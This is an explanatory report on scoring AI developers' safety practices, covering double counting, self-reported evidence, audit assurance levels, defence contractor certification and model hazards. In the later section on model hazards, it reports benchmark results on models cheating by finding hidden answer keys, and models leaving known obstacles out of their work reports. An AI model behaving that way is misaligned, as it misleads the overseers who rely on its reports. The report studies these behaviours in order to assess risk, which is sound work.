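The correlation of 0.91 doesn't prove that SaferAI counts anything twice. A company with experienced risk managers and a generous budget will probably write better sections on both identification and analysis, so the scores for the two could be closely correlated even if they measure different things.

Some practices are also meant to be adopted together. Stelling and colleagues want each framework to pair a measure of danger with a measure of how well the safeguards work, so that reaching a threshold on the first triggers a required threshold on the second. Companies that write down the first measure probably tend to write down the second. But a policy that describes a danger without saying how strong the safeguards must be is clearly worse than one that does both, so each measure deserves points.

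A better test is to imagine changing only one fact and see which scores would change. Readers can check SaferAI's published quotations to see whether the same sentence earned points in both groups. If it did, and the two criteria give credit for the same thing, this is double counting. If each score is based on separate evidence, the correlation more likely reflects how good the companies are.

The correlation can also depend on a single company. In the AI Safety Index, eight companies have results for all four sets of model tests. Across those companies, the correlations between pairs of tests range from 0.67 to 0.87. The Center for AI Safety's scores are reversed in this calculation because lower is better. Without Mistral, which came last on all four, the correlations range from 0.31 to 0.67. With so few companies, these figures are weak evidence of how much the tests overlap.

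A low correlation doesn't rule out double counting. If every company in an index had signed the Seoul commitments, signing would not correlate with anything, but a company that withdrew its signature could still lose points in two domains.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to count each fact only once. The Future of Life Institute could drop the Seoul indicator, or limit it to promises that the framework domain doesn't cover. It could also give companies credit for the content of their survey answers but not for returning the survey. This would lose a little information, since the scores would no longer reflect a company's willingness to answer questions.

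The rule needs some care when one fact has two effects. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its frontier models. The index counts this in its favour under user privacy, because customers can run the models on their own computers, and against it under protection from fine-tuning, because anyone can retrain the models to remove their safeguards. Both effects are real, so keeping only one would make the index worse. The designer should state that the double counting is deliberate.

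Designers can find many overlaps by drawing a causal diagram before they choose any weights. The insurer's diagram for Larkfield might include this chain:

contractor's copy → easier theft → theft → lost lead and customers' claims

All three of the insurer's overlapping criteria would be at the start of the chain. When two criteria are on the same chain, the insurer should normally score only one. It can keep both if the later one also depends on something the insurer can't observe directly, such as how quickly Larkfield's staff react to a break-in. The diagram records the designer's beliefs about causes, and two designers may well disagree, but they can see which causes they disagree about.

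Drawing it first matters because removing a criterion after companies have scores helps some of them and hurts others. The insurer would then have to convince Larkfield's competitors that it hadn't removed two criteria to favour Larkfield.

Merging works well when several criteria are mostly repeated measurements of one thing. If the insurer merged its three criteria on copies of the weights, it would have eight criteria, and the contractor's copy would count for 12.5% instead of 30%. If the Future of Life Institute merged its four sets of model tests, their share of the current harms domain would fall from 44% to 17%. The institute would still average out errors across the tests, but it should publish the separate results so that readers can see that Z.ai's model did much better on one test than on another.

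Keeping separate totals for inherent risk and controls prevents an assessor from crediting a control in both. Encryption can then raise Larkfield's total for controls but can't lower its inherent risk. A cybersecurity tool that US bank regulators have since retired kept the two separate. But no developer operates without controls, so to score inherent risk the assessor has to estimate how often thieves would succeed if there were none. Separate totals also don't remove any overlaps within each total. For example, the three criteria on Larkfield's contractor would all be in the total for controls.

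The last remedy is to change the weights until each criterion has the influence the designer wants. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, weights of about 49% for the independent criterion and 26% for each of the other two would give all three equal influence.

Often no sensible weights will give each criterion its intended influence. Suppose one criterion has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others, which have a correlation of only 0.2 with each other. Equal influence would then require weights of −50%, 75% and 75%, so a company would lose points for doing better on the first criterion. Paruolo and colleagues show that only one set of weights can achieve the stated importance, so if that set includes a negative weight, the designer has to change the target or the criteria. In the indices they studied, correlations often prevented designers from giving criteria the importance they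 had announced.

Even when the weights are positive, the method adjusts them for every correlation, so it would reduce the weight of two separate good practices just because well-run companies tend to have both. The weights would also change whenever a company joined or left the index. Mistral's arrival in the latest AI Safety Index would have changed the weights of the four sets of model tests, and therefore other companies' totals, even if those companies' models had behaved the same.

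An insurer could use the calculation as a warning that some criteria have more influence than it expected. It would still have to read the criteria and the evidence behind each score to decide what to do about them. For Larkfield, the insurer would have to notice that three zeros came from the same copy.

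## Self-assessment and unverified evidence

The insurer knows about the contractor's copy of Larkfield's model weights only because Larkfield mentioned it in the security summary. If Larkfield had left it out, the insurer would have given full marks on all three criteria about copies, and Larkfield's total would have been 30 points higher with the same controls.

Self-assessment bias is the systematic gap between what a company reports about itself and what an independent assessor would find. Changing the weights in a scoring framework cannot remove this bias, because the error is in the scores themselves.

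### Four sources of error

Some companies lie. Larkfield might tell the insurer that it logs every use of the weights even though its managers know that the logging system broke in the spring.

A company can also be honestly mistaken. Larkfield's head of security, for example, may believe the company could delete every copy of the weights within a day, though nobody there has ever tried.

A developer can mislead an insurer through selective disclosure without stating anything false. Suppose Larkfield hired two firms to try to break into its network. One gave up after a week, and the other got in within an afternoon. If Larkfield shows the insurer only the first firm's report, the insurer could think the network is more secure than it is, even though everything in the report is true.

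Finally, the assessor may have an interest in the result. A testing firm that earns half its income from Larkfield has a reason to word its findings gently, even if nobody at Larkfield asks it to.

These errors need different remedies. The threat of a fine might deter the lie about logging, but it wouldn't help the head of security, who needs a rehearsal. Neither a fine nor a rehearsal would get the second firm's report disclosed. An audit could catch all three, but only if the auditor is independent and has enough access.

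### How unverified evidence can reverse a ranking

A small model shows how much damage inflated answers can do:

reported score = true score + inflation × unverified share

The true score is what a fully informed, independent assessor would give. Inflation is the number of points by which the company would overstate its score if nobody checked. The unverified share is the part of the score, by weight, that is supported only by the company's own statements.

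Suppose Larkfield's true score is 50, its inflation is 20 points and 75% of its evidence is unverified. Its reported score is 50 + 20 × 0.75 = 65. Penmoor has a true score of 55, and an auditor has checked all of its evidence, so it reports 55. Larkfield therefore ranks ten points ahead of Penmoor, although its true score is five points lower.

A reader who knows the unverified share can calculate Larkfield's true score for any assumed inflation. The score is 65 − 0.75 × inflation, which falls below Penmoor's 55 once inflation exceeds about 13 points. Larkfield's true score would be about 61 with inflation of 5 points, and it would deserve first place, but with inflation of 30 points it would be 42.5. Because the reader can only guess the inflation, they can't tell which company should rank higher.

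If every company had the same inflation and the same unverified share, all the scores would be too high by the same amount and the ranking would be correct. But if the insurer only covered companies with a score of at least 60, it could still cover some whose true scores were well below that.

The model assumes that verified evidence is correct, so it doesn't account for assessors who have an interest in the result. It also assumes that errors raise scores, but some raters give zero for anything they can't find, which lowers the score of a secretive company with good practices. Such a company has negative inflation, and an audit would raise its score.

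### How defence contractors score themselves

The US Department of Defense has years of experience with companies that score their own security. It buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. Contractors must meet 110 security requirements to protect this information, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

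eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* (2026) sets out the official calculation. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for every requirement it doesn't meet:

| Effect of the gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Could let someone exploit the network significantly or take protected information | 5 |
| Has a specific and confined effect on security | 3 |
| Has a limited or indirect effect | 1 |

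For example, a contractor loses 5 points if it doesn't use multi-factor authentication, which asks users for proof of identity besides a password. It loses 3 if it requires this only for remote users and those with special privileges. A contractor can lose 5 points on each of 44 requirements, so totals can fall far below zero, to a minimum of −203.

A contractor can't use draft policies as evidence, and a plan to meet a requirement later earns no points. But a requirement that doesn't apply counts as met, so a contractor that wrongly decides a requirement doesn't apply gets the same score as one that meets it.

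The department also labels scores by who produced them. Under the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (Federal Register, 2020), contractors carry out Basic assessments themselves, and government assessors carry out Medium and High ones. Buyers can use the label to judge how much confidence to have in the score. The government posts its own results to the same database (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Raters of AI developers could easily copy this by printing beside each score the name of whoever checked the evidence.

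In 2019 the US Department of Defense's inspector general found that contractors didn't consistently implement the department's cybersecurity requirements. Until then, the department had mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied and had checked only some of them, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The department responded by creating the certification programme in 2020, which it revised in 2024. Contractors that handle sensitive defence information would need an accredited outside firm to assess them every three years.

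The inspector general's finding is good evidence that promises alone didn't secure contractors' computers. It doesn't show how many points a typical contractor adds to its own score, which an insurer would need to know to estimate score inflation.

A survey provides weaker evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a poll of 302 contractors published in August by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average self-reported score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Only 1% thought they were completely ready for certification.

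One explanation is that contractors read the requirements more carefully as outside audits approached, and realized how much they had been guessing. That would make honest overconfidence a bigger problem than lying. But a contractor can doubt a correct score, and CyberSheath stands to gain when contractors doubt theirs.

The outside audits were due to begin on 10 November 2026. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that the Pentagon suspended them on 13 July, after small suppliers complained of high costs and long waits for auditors. GAO had warned in March that the department hadn't documented how it would deal with a shortage of assessors.

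A memo of 3 September then told contracting officers to remove the audit requirement from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More Work*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme in October. The pause was still in place at the time of a congressional hearing on 18 November, and most contractors still score themselves for now.

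Cost explains much of this. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. About two-thirds of the cost would therefore remain without an outside assessor, presumably because meeting and documenting the requirements is itself expensive. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the head of a five-person company who faced a bill of just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessor and any repairs. Cost is a serious objection for a machine shop, but these amounts would be negligible for Larkfield, which has sales of $3 billion a year.

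Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, raised a different objection, that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment only shows how a company is doing at one moment. This is true, but a self-assessment also shows only one moment, and nobody outside the company checks it.

### A false answer on an insurance form

Insurers can punish a false answer after a loss. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), Travelers asked a US federal court to cancel a cyber policy because of statements about multi-factor authentication in a manufacturer's application. After a ransomware attack, Travelers had found that the manufacturer used that authentication only to protect its firewall, not its servers. The parties agreed to cancel the policy, so no court decided whether the manufacturer had lied or misunderstood the question.

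The threat of losing cover gives every applicant a reason to check its answers, and the insurer pays for an investigation only when someone makes a claim. But the threat works only for answers precise enough to be proved false. An investigator could disprove a statement from Larkfield that "only forty employees can read the weights", but not one that it "takes access to model weights seriously".

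Cancelling a policy also protects the insurer rather than the people the company has harmed. If thieves used Larkfield's stolen model to attack hospitals and the insurer then cancelled Larkfield's cover, the hospitals would be less likely to receive compensation. A regulator would therefore much rather find the false answer before the theft.

### Unverified evidence in ratings of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Since it can't see how much they spend on protecting model weights, it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute if the reader is worried about theft, because a developer can test thoroughly whether its model could break into other people's computers and still neglect the security of its own.

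Only five of the nine companies in the institute's Summer 2026 index answered its 35-question survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Those five also took the top five places, probably partly because companies with better practices are more willing to answer questions and partly because their answers earned points that the other four missed.

xAI shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. It had answered every survey since the first edition of the index, but it didn't answer this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its practices may have got worse, or the reviewers may simply have had less evidence. The institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

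The survey now also asks companies about their outside evaluators, including any financial ties, governance ties or commercial dependence. These questions address assessors' conflicts of interest, but the company being rated answers them. The institute publishes the answers in full, so an evaluator or employee who knows an answer is wrong could at least object.

SaferAI's ratings have a different gap, since they cover only written policies. Stelling and colleagues defend this by arguing that companies should document the practices being rated, so a low score probably means the policy describes inadequate risk management. They concede that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company manages risk better or worse than its policy describes.

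Another problem is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes. This could have raised G42's score in two ways. The scorers, all SaferAI staff, may have been generous to a text their own organisation had worked on. Or SaferAI may have steered G42 towards the practices its criteria reward, in which case G42's points are genuine but are weaker evidence of how much thought G42 gave to those practices.

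G42 ranks third, 3 points above Meta, and slightly generous scoring could explain that lead. Giving G42 50% instead of 25% on criteria that make up 12% of the total would add 3 points. An outsider could check whether G42 keeps its lead by regrading it from the quotations SaferAI published. The simplest fix would have been to ask someone outside SaferAI to do that before publication.

A developer's self-assessment can involve a conflict of interest even when its AI models do the rating instead of people. In September 2026, Anthropic used its own models to rate how far AI leads the company's research. It is unclear whether a company would want such a rating to be too high or too low, since a high one suggests fast progress to investors but more danger to regulators. A second set of ratings, made by people or by another developer's model, would give readers a comparison.

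### Attaching evidence to answers

The easiest remedy is to ask for evidence with every answer. If Larkfield answers that only forty employees can read the weights, it should attach the list of permissions and an access log. This catches some lies and many mistakes, because whoever collects the log may notice that it lists forty-six people.

Reviewing evidence does little to prevent selective disclosure if Larkfield chooses the evidence. Suppose employees break the access rule on 10% of days. If Larkfield picks the twenty days of logs that the insurer sees, it can easily pick twenty days without violations. If the insurer picks the days at random, the chance that all twenty are free of violations is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Random sampling costs the insurer almost nothing extra, but it still relies on Larkfield not to alter the logs.

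Some evidence is also too sensitive to attach. A detailed map of where Larkfield keeps its weights would be useful to a thief, and the insurer's computers may be less secure than Larkfield's. The assessor probably has to view this kind of evidence at the company and leave with only notes.

### Discounting unverified claims

A rater can also subtract points for whatever it couldn't check. If a completely unverified score loses 20 points, Larkfield loses 20 × 0.75 = 15 points and returns to its true score of 50. The correction is exact only because the 15-point deduction happens to equal Larkfield's inflation.

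A third invented developer, Ashcombe, has a true score of 60. It is entirely honest, but 75% of its evidence is unverified too. The table shows the results under two discounts.

| Company | True score | Discount of 10 | Discount of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashcombe | 60 | 52.5 | 45 |
| Penmoor | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Larkfield | 50 | 57.5 | 50 |

With a discount of 10, the ranking is the reverse of the true one. With a discount of 20, Larkfield and Penmoor are in the right order, but the best company comes last. No single discount can correct both Ashcombe's and Larkfield's scores, because a company's score is too high if its inflation exceeds the discount and too low if its inflation is less than the discount.

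The discount gives Ashcombe a good reason to get its evidence checked, since an audit would restore its score to 60. With a discount of 10, Larkfield would lose 7.5 points by agreeing to the same audit. A rater could learn something from which companies volunteer, provided audits are available and companies can afford them.

A rater that doesn't want to guess how much a score is inflated can publish the score with the share that is unverified. "65, of which three-quarters unverified" is clumsy, but it warns readers without lowering Ashcombe's score.

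### Four levels of assurance

Audits can range from three weeks with one model to several years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, mostly from the outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
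| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, past incidents, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, staff and internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus the hardware, with surprise inspections and several independent teams | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet |

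At the lowest level, auditors take most of what the company tells them as true. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They might repeat a sample of the company's tests or check that the model they are examining is the one customers use.

The levels correspond fairly well to the sources of error. An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results, so it should correct most honest overconfidence and some selective disclosure. Detecting deliberate fraud mostly requires AAL-3 or above. An insurer that suspects Larkfield of lying would therefore learn little from a clean AAL-1 report, although it would learn something from a bad one.

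Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they were unsure about the timing of both.

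The cost estimates are very rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Larkfield's expected loss from theft is $40 million a year even with its controls in place, so it could easily justify paying for AAL-2. Frontier developers can't use the defence suppliers' argument that audits would ruin them. Qualified auditors and developers' willingness to give them access are probably scarcer than money. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

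A careful audit can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the part it examined, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might find that Larkfield's public service has excellent login security and never learn about the contractor's copy of the weights. Or the auditor might approve the public chatbot without examining a riskier AI agent that Larkfield uses internally with far broader permissions.

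Audit results also go out of date. Larkfield changes its software every week, and a new tool or a looser filter could make the model more dangerous even if the model itself stays the same. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The insurer could then treat a lapsed finding as unverified.

Many of the paper's contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company or at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. Such organisations would gain from a rule requiring more audits. The contributors' account of what an auditor can miss is easier to trust than their argument for buying audits, because it weakens the case for their own product.

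### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a developer for months or years can watch it make decisions. Suppose Larkfield's safety team wants to delay a release and the product team overrules it. A visiting auditor would see the final memo, which might not mention the argument. An embedded evaluator with access to internal messages could read the argument.

AAL-3 comes close to this arrangement. Its auditors have continuous access to internal messages about safety, review major training runs and releases as they happen, and can examine anything that worries them. If they couldn't choose what to examine, a company could confine them to its best-run department.

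On-site evaluators may also grow too close to the people they assess. They eat lunch together, and some evaluators will later want jobs at the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Rotating the evaluators would also help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

Evaluators' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. If Larkfield can veto their reports, the insurer may never hear about the overruled safety team. Developers can fairly keep trade secrets and security details private, so the usual compromise is a full report for the board and perhaps the regulator, and a shorter public version. The evaluators should at least be free to say publicly that the company refused them access.

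### Audits required by law

Voluntary audits have a selection problem, since Larkfield would lose points by agreeing to one. A legal requirement removes that choice. Illinois's SB 315, one of the state laws that the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers as background, provides for annual audits from 2028.

An annual audit could fall anywhere from AAL-1 to AAL-3, so an insurer can't learn much just from knowing that a developer has had one. The insurer should find out how long the auditors spent, which systems they chose for themselves and what the company refused to show them.

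The defence department's experience suggests that deadlines can slip. It planned its audits for years, then suspended them four months before they were due, partly because there weren't enough assessors. Illinois has far fewer companies to cover, but auditing a frontier developer takes rarer skills. If too few audit firms are ready by 2028, developers may get hurried, shallow audits that still satisfy the law.

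### Who pays the auditor

In most of these arrangements, the audited company pays the auditor. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million of its $4 million annual revenue from an AAL-2 audit of Larkfield. If the firm writes a harsh report, Larkfield could hire a more lenient firm the next year, and the first firm could lose a quarter of its revenue.

Having many clients reduces the pressure. With twenty clients of Larkfield's size, the firm would risk only 5% of its income by losing one. But the Future of Life Institute grades just nine companies, and no audit firm will get all of them as clients. A firm that specialises in frontier AI will therefore nearly always depend heavily on a few developers, unless it also does other work.

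Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties and setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. For AAL-3, they want audits to be funded by someone other than the audited company. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors. Larkfield would still pay, but it couldn't choose or fire its auditor.

Other payers have their own interests. An insurer that would cover Larkfield's losses wants to know the truth before it signs, but it might be happy with an overly gloomy report that justifies a higher premium. A campaign group might also prefer a gloomy report. Independence from the developer is probably still the most valuable kind, because the developer also controls access. Even an auditor with outside funding will hesitate to offend a company that can deny it access, unless the law or a contract guarantees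 that access.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The defence programme has an accreditation body for its assessors, and government staff inspect the computer security of firms that want to become assessors. Such oversight would detect incompetence more easily than a tendency to soften findings, because a softly worded report can still be accurate.

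### Policies written to suit the score

Companies can use a published scoring system to improve their practices or only to improve the wording of their documents. SaferAI publishes suggestions for raising each company's score on each of its 65 criteria. Larkfield could have a lawyer add the recommended sentences to its safety framework and gain points within a week without changing anything else. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage commitments that companies make mainly for their reputation.

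Even copied promises have some value. Once Larkfield has promised an outside audit, its employees, customers and journalists can ask where the audit is, and the company could be fined under California's SB 53 if it doesn't get one. Some companies also improve their practices by first writing down what they should be doing.

However, the threat of fines can make policies vaguer. A lawyer who wants to protect Larkfield would change "we will pause training" to "we may consider pausing training". SaferAI gives the second version a lower score. Larkfield has to decide whether a few points in a rating are worth the legal risk, and many companies will decide they aren't.

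A company can also fit its policy to a model it already has. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI then released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Stelling and colleagues report that the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. It may have had other reasons for removing them, but nobody can now hold Grok 4 to them. A rater that scores only the latest version would miss this change, so raters should keep old versions and ask companies to explain any commitment they remove.

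Keeping the criteria secret would make such tailoring harder, but companies then couldn't challenge a mistaken score or learn what good practice looks like. It makes more sense to publish the criteria and keep the checks unpredictable. The insurer can tell Larkfield months in advance that it will read the access logs, as long as Larkfield doesn't know which days' logs it will request.

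## How the hazards of a model enter the developer's score

Suppose the insurer reads the logs for the days it picked and finds nothing wrong. A week later, Larkfield releases a new model that can break into a company's network without human help. Larkfield's staff, policies, cloud provider and test contractor haven't changed, so its scores for controls stay the same. But a thief or a dishonest customer could now do far more damage with its model.

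The new danger is a model-level hazard, which comes from what a particular model can do or tends to do rather than from how the company is run. Larkfield sells only access to its model, so a score that leaves out the model probably misses most of the company's technology risk.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do without safeguards. To measure it, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI tested models without the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would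 succeed.

This doesn't show that an ordinary customer could do the same. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The network also had no real users and no security team watching for attacks, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better protected than many real company networks.

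Tendency is what a model does when it has a choice. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety that measures how often models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok had a rate of 78%.

Safeguards are technical measures that stop a model from producing dangerous output even when someone is trying to get it. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers.

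OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on robustness to attack, alignment (roughly, whether the model does what people intend) and dangerous capabilities.

A single release can move different hazards in different directions. thezvi's blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings on its November models. The models were OpenAI's most capable yet at cybersecurity. They behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

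A model's hazards are not properties of the company that developed it, because two models from one developer can differ widely and one model can behave differently for different customers. For example, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that an instruction like "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating.

Safeguards are the closest to being a property of the company, because the developer runs the filters and monitors around its own service. But if someone steals the weights, those no longer apply, and the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse.

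### The model as one more criterion

The easiest way to include the model is to add it to the index as another weighted criterion.

Suppose Larkfield's new model has a hazard of 10 and Penmoor's model has a hazard of 2, which means Larkfield's has five times as much potential harm. Larkfield's controls prevent 80% of the harm and Penmoor's prevent 40%, so the insurer scores their controls at 80 and 40. It also converts each hazard into a safety score between 0 and 100, which gives Larkfield 0 and Penmoor 80.

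If the model's safety has a weight of 10%, Larkfield's total is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, and Penmoor's is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44. Penmoor would score higher than Larkfield only if the weight were more than a third.

The AI Safety Index comes close to this method. If all the indicators in its current harms domain counted equally, the four sets of model tests would make up about 7% of a company's total score.

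This is simple and anyone can recalculate it, but it has two faults. Good scores on unrelated criteria, such as whistleblowing, can make up for a very dangerous model. Better controls also earn the same points whether the model is dangerous or nearly harmless. If Larkfield and Penmoor each prevented another 10% of the harm their own models could do, each would gain 9 points, although Larkfield would have prevented five times as much harm.

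### Multiplying the hazard

The insurer could instead multiply:

residual risk = hazard × reach × share of harm not prevented

Reach is a measure of how many people can get at the dangerous capability. Suppose it is 1 for both companies.

Larkfield: 10 × 1 × 0.2 = 2.0

Penmoor: 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2

Larkfield prevents twice as large a share of its potential harm as Penmoor does, but its residual risk is two-thirds higher. It would have to prevent 88% of that harm to bring its residual risk down to Penmoor's. An insurer that based discounts only on the quality of controls would charge Larkfield less than Penmoor, even though Larkfield is the larger risk.

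Reach can change quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI let only vetted security teams use its most capable cybersecurity model, then began selling models with comparable capabilities to the public two weeks later. If reach rose from 0.01 to 1 and nothing else changed, residual risk would grow a hundredfold.

According to UNIAN, OpenAI says that the public version has stricter restrictions and that customers must pass a separate check to use its cybersecurity functions. The assessor should therefore count only the people who can use the dangerous capability, and should not also credit the access check as a safeguard, because that would count the check twice.

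The multiplier's main weakness is the last term, because nobody knows what share of harm a safeguard prevents. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in a test, and each later attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter may still help, since repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice and close the account. How much it helps depends on how quickly the developer reacts, which the blocking rate doesn't measure.

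Errors in this term also matter more as safeguards get better. For example, preventing 99% of the harm instead of 98% halves the residual risk.

The insurer can at least work with ranges. If Larkfield prevents between 70% and 90% of the harm, its residual risk is between 1.0 and 3.0. If Penmoor prevents between 30% and 50%, its residual risk is between 1.0 and 1.4. The ranges overlap, so the insurer can't be sure that Larkfield is riskier, but it can see that Larkfield's worst case is much worse than Penmoor's.

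The hazard scores have to be real quantities too, because multiplying ordinal grades, such as 1-to-5 ratings, gives numbers that mean very little.

### Letting capability set the required controls

Safety frameworks suggest a third method, in which the model's capability determines how strong the controls must be. The company's score is then the gap between the controls it needs and the ones it has.

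The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how members use capability thresholds. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer must decide whether the risk that would remain with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or train it further.

Suppose the insurer requires controls that prevent 30% of the harm for a model with a hazard of 2, and 95% for one with a hazard of 10. Penmoor then meets its requirement, and Larkfield falls short by 15 percentage points.

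| Method | Larkfield | Penmoor |
|---|---|---|
| One more criterion, with a 10% weight (higher is better) | 72 | 44 |
| Multiplier (lower is better) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Shortfall in percentage points (lower is better) | 15 | 0 |

In practice, the insurer would probably require specific controls, such as protecting the model's weights to one of RAND's security levels. It could then measure how far the developer falls short of those requirements without estimating what share of harm each control prevents.

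OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three models in that family as High for cybersecurity. Two of them, Sol and Terra, could find software flaws and pieces of the code needed to exploit them, but in tests they couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves.

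GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by, among other measures, isolating its internal systems more strictly and encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

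Suppose Larkfield had met every requirement for a High model and then trained a Critical one with the same controls. Its shortfall would rise from zero to a large value, even though none of its practices had gotten worse. That is the right result, because the new model requires stronger controls.

The method also doesn't penalise a developer just for having a capable model, and it shows the developer what to fix. But a developer with a shortfall of zero can still pose a risk. A developer with a Critical model and all the required controls gets the same score as one whose model could do little harm, yet it can cause a far larger loss if a control fails. The insurer should therefore publish the capability level beside the shortfall.

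The requirements themselves can also change. According to the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members' 2025 policies, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to disclose the change publicly. Google and Anthropic had their own provisions for responding to less careful competitors.

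Developers have a reason to compare a new model only with what is already on the market. If a dangerous capability is available elsewhere without safeguards, one company's restraint prevents less harm and loses it customers. But if every developer makes only this comparison, risk can build up in small steps, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each add 5% to the existing risk, no single step looks serious, but the total rises by 63%.

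A rater can set its own requirements and keep them fixed so that a competitor's bad behavior doesn't reduce a developer's shortfall.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The developer usually decides which safeguards its model needs. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards for each model. Brundage and colleagues say that even the best outside assessments of AI developers lack features that are standard in assessments of more established industries.

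A developer has an interest in finding that its model is just below a threshold, because crossing one brings extra costs and may cause a delay. A developer's finding that its model has reached Critical is therefore more believable than a finding that it hasn't, though not completely reliable, since a frightening label can also advertise how capable the model is.

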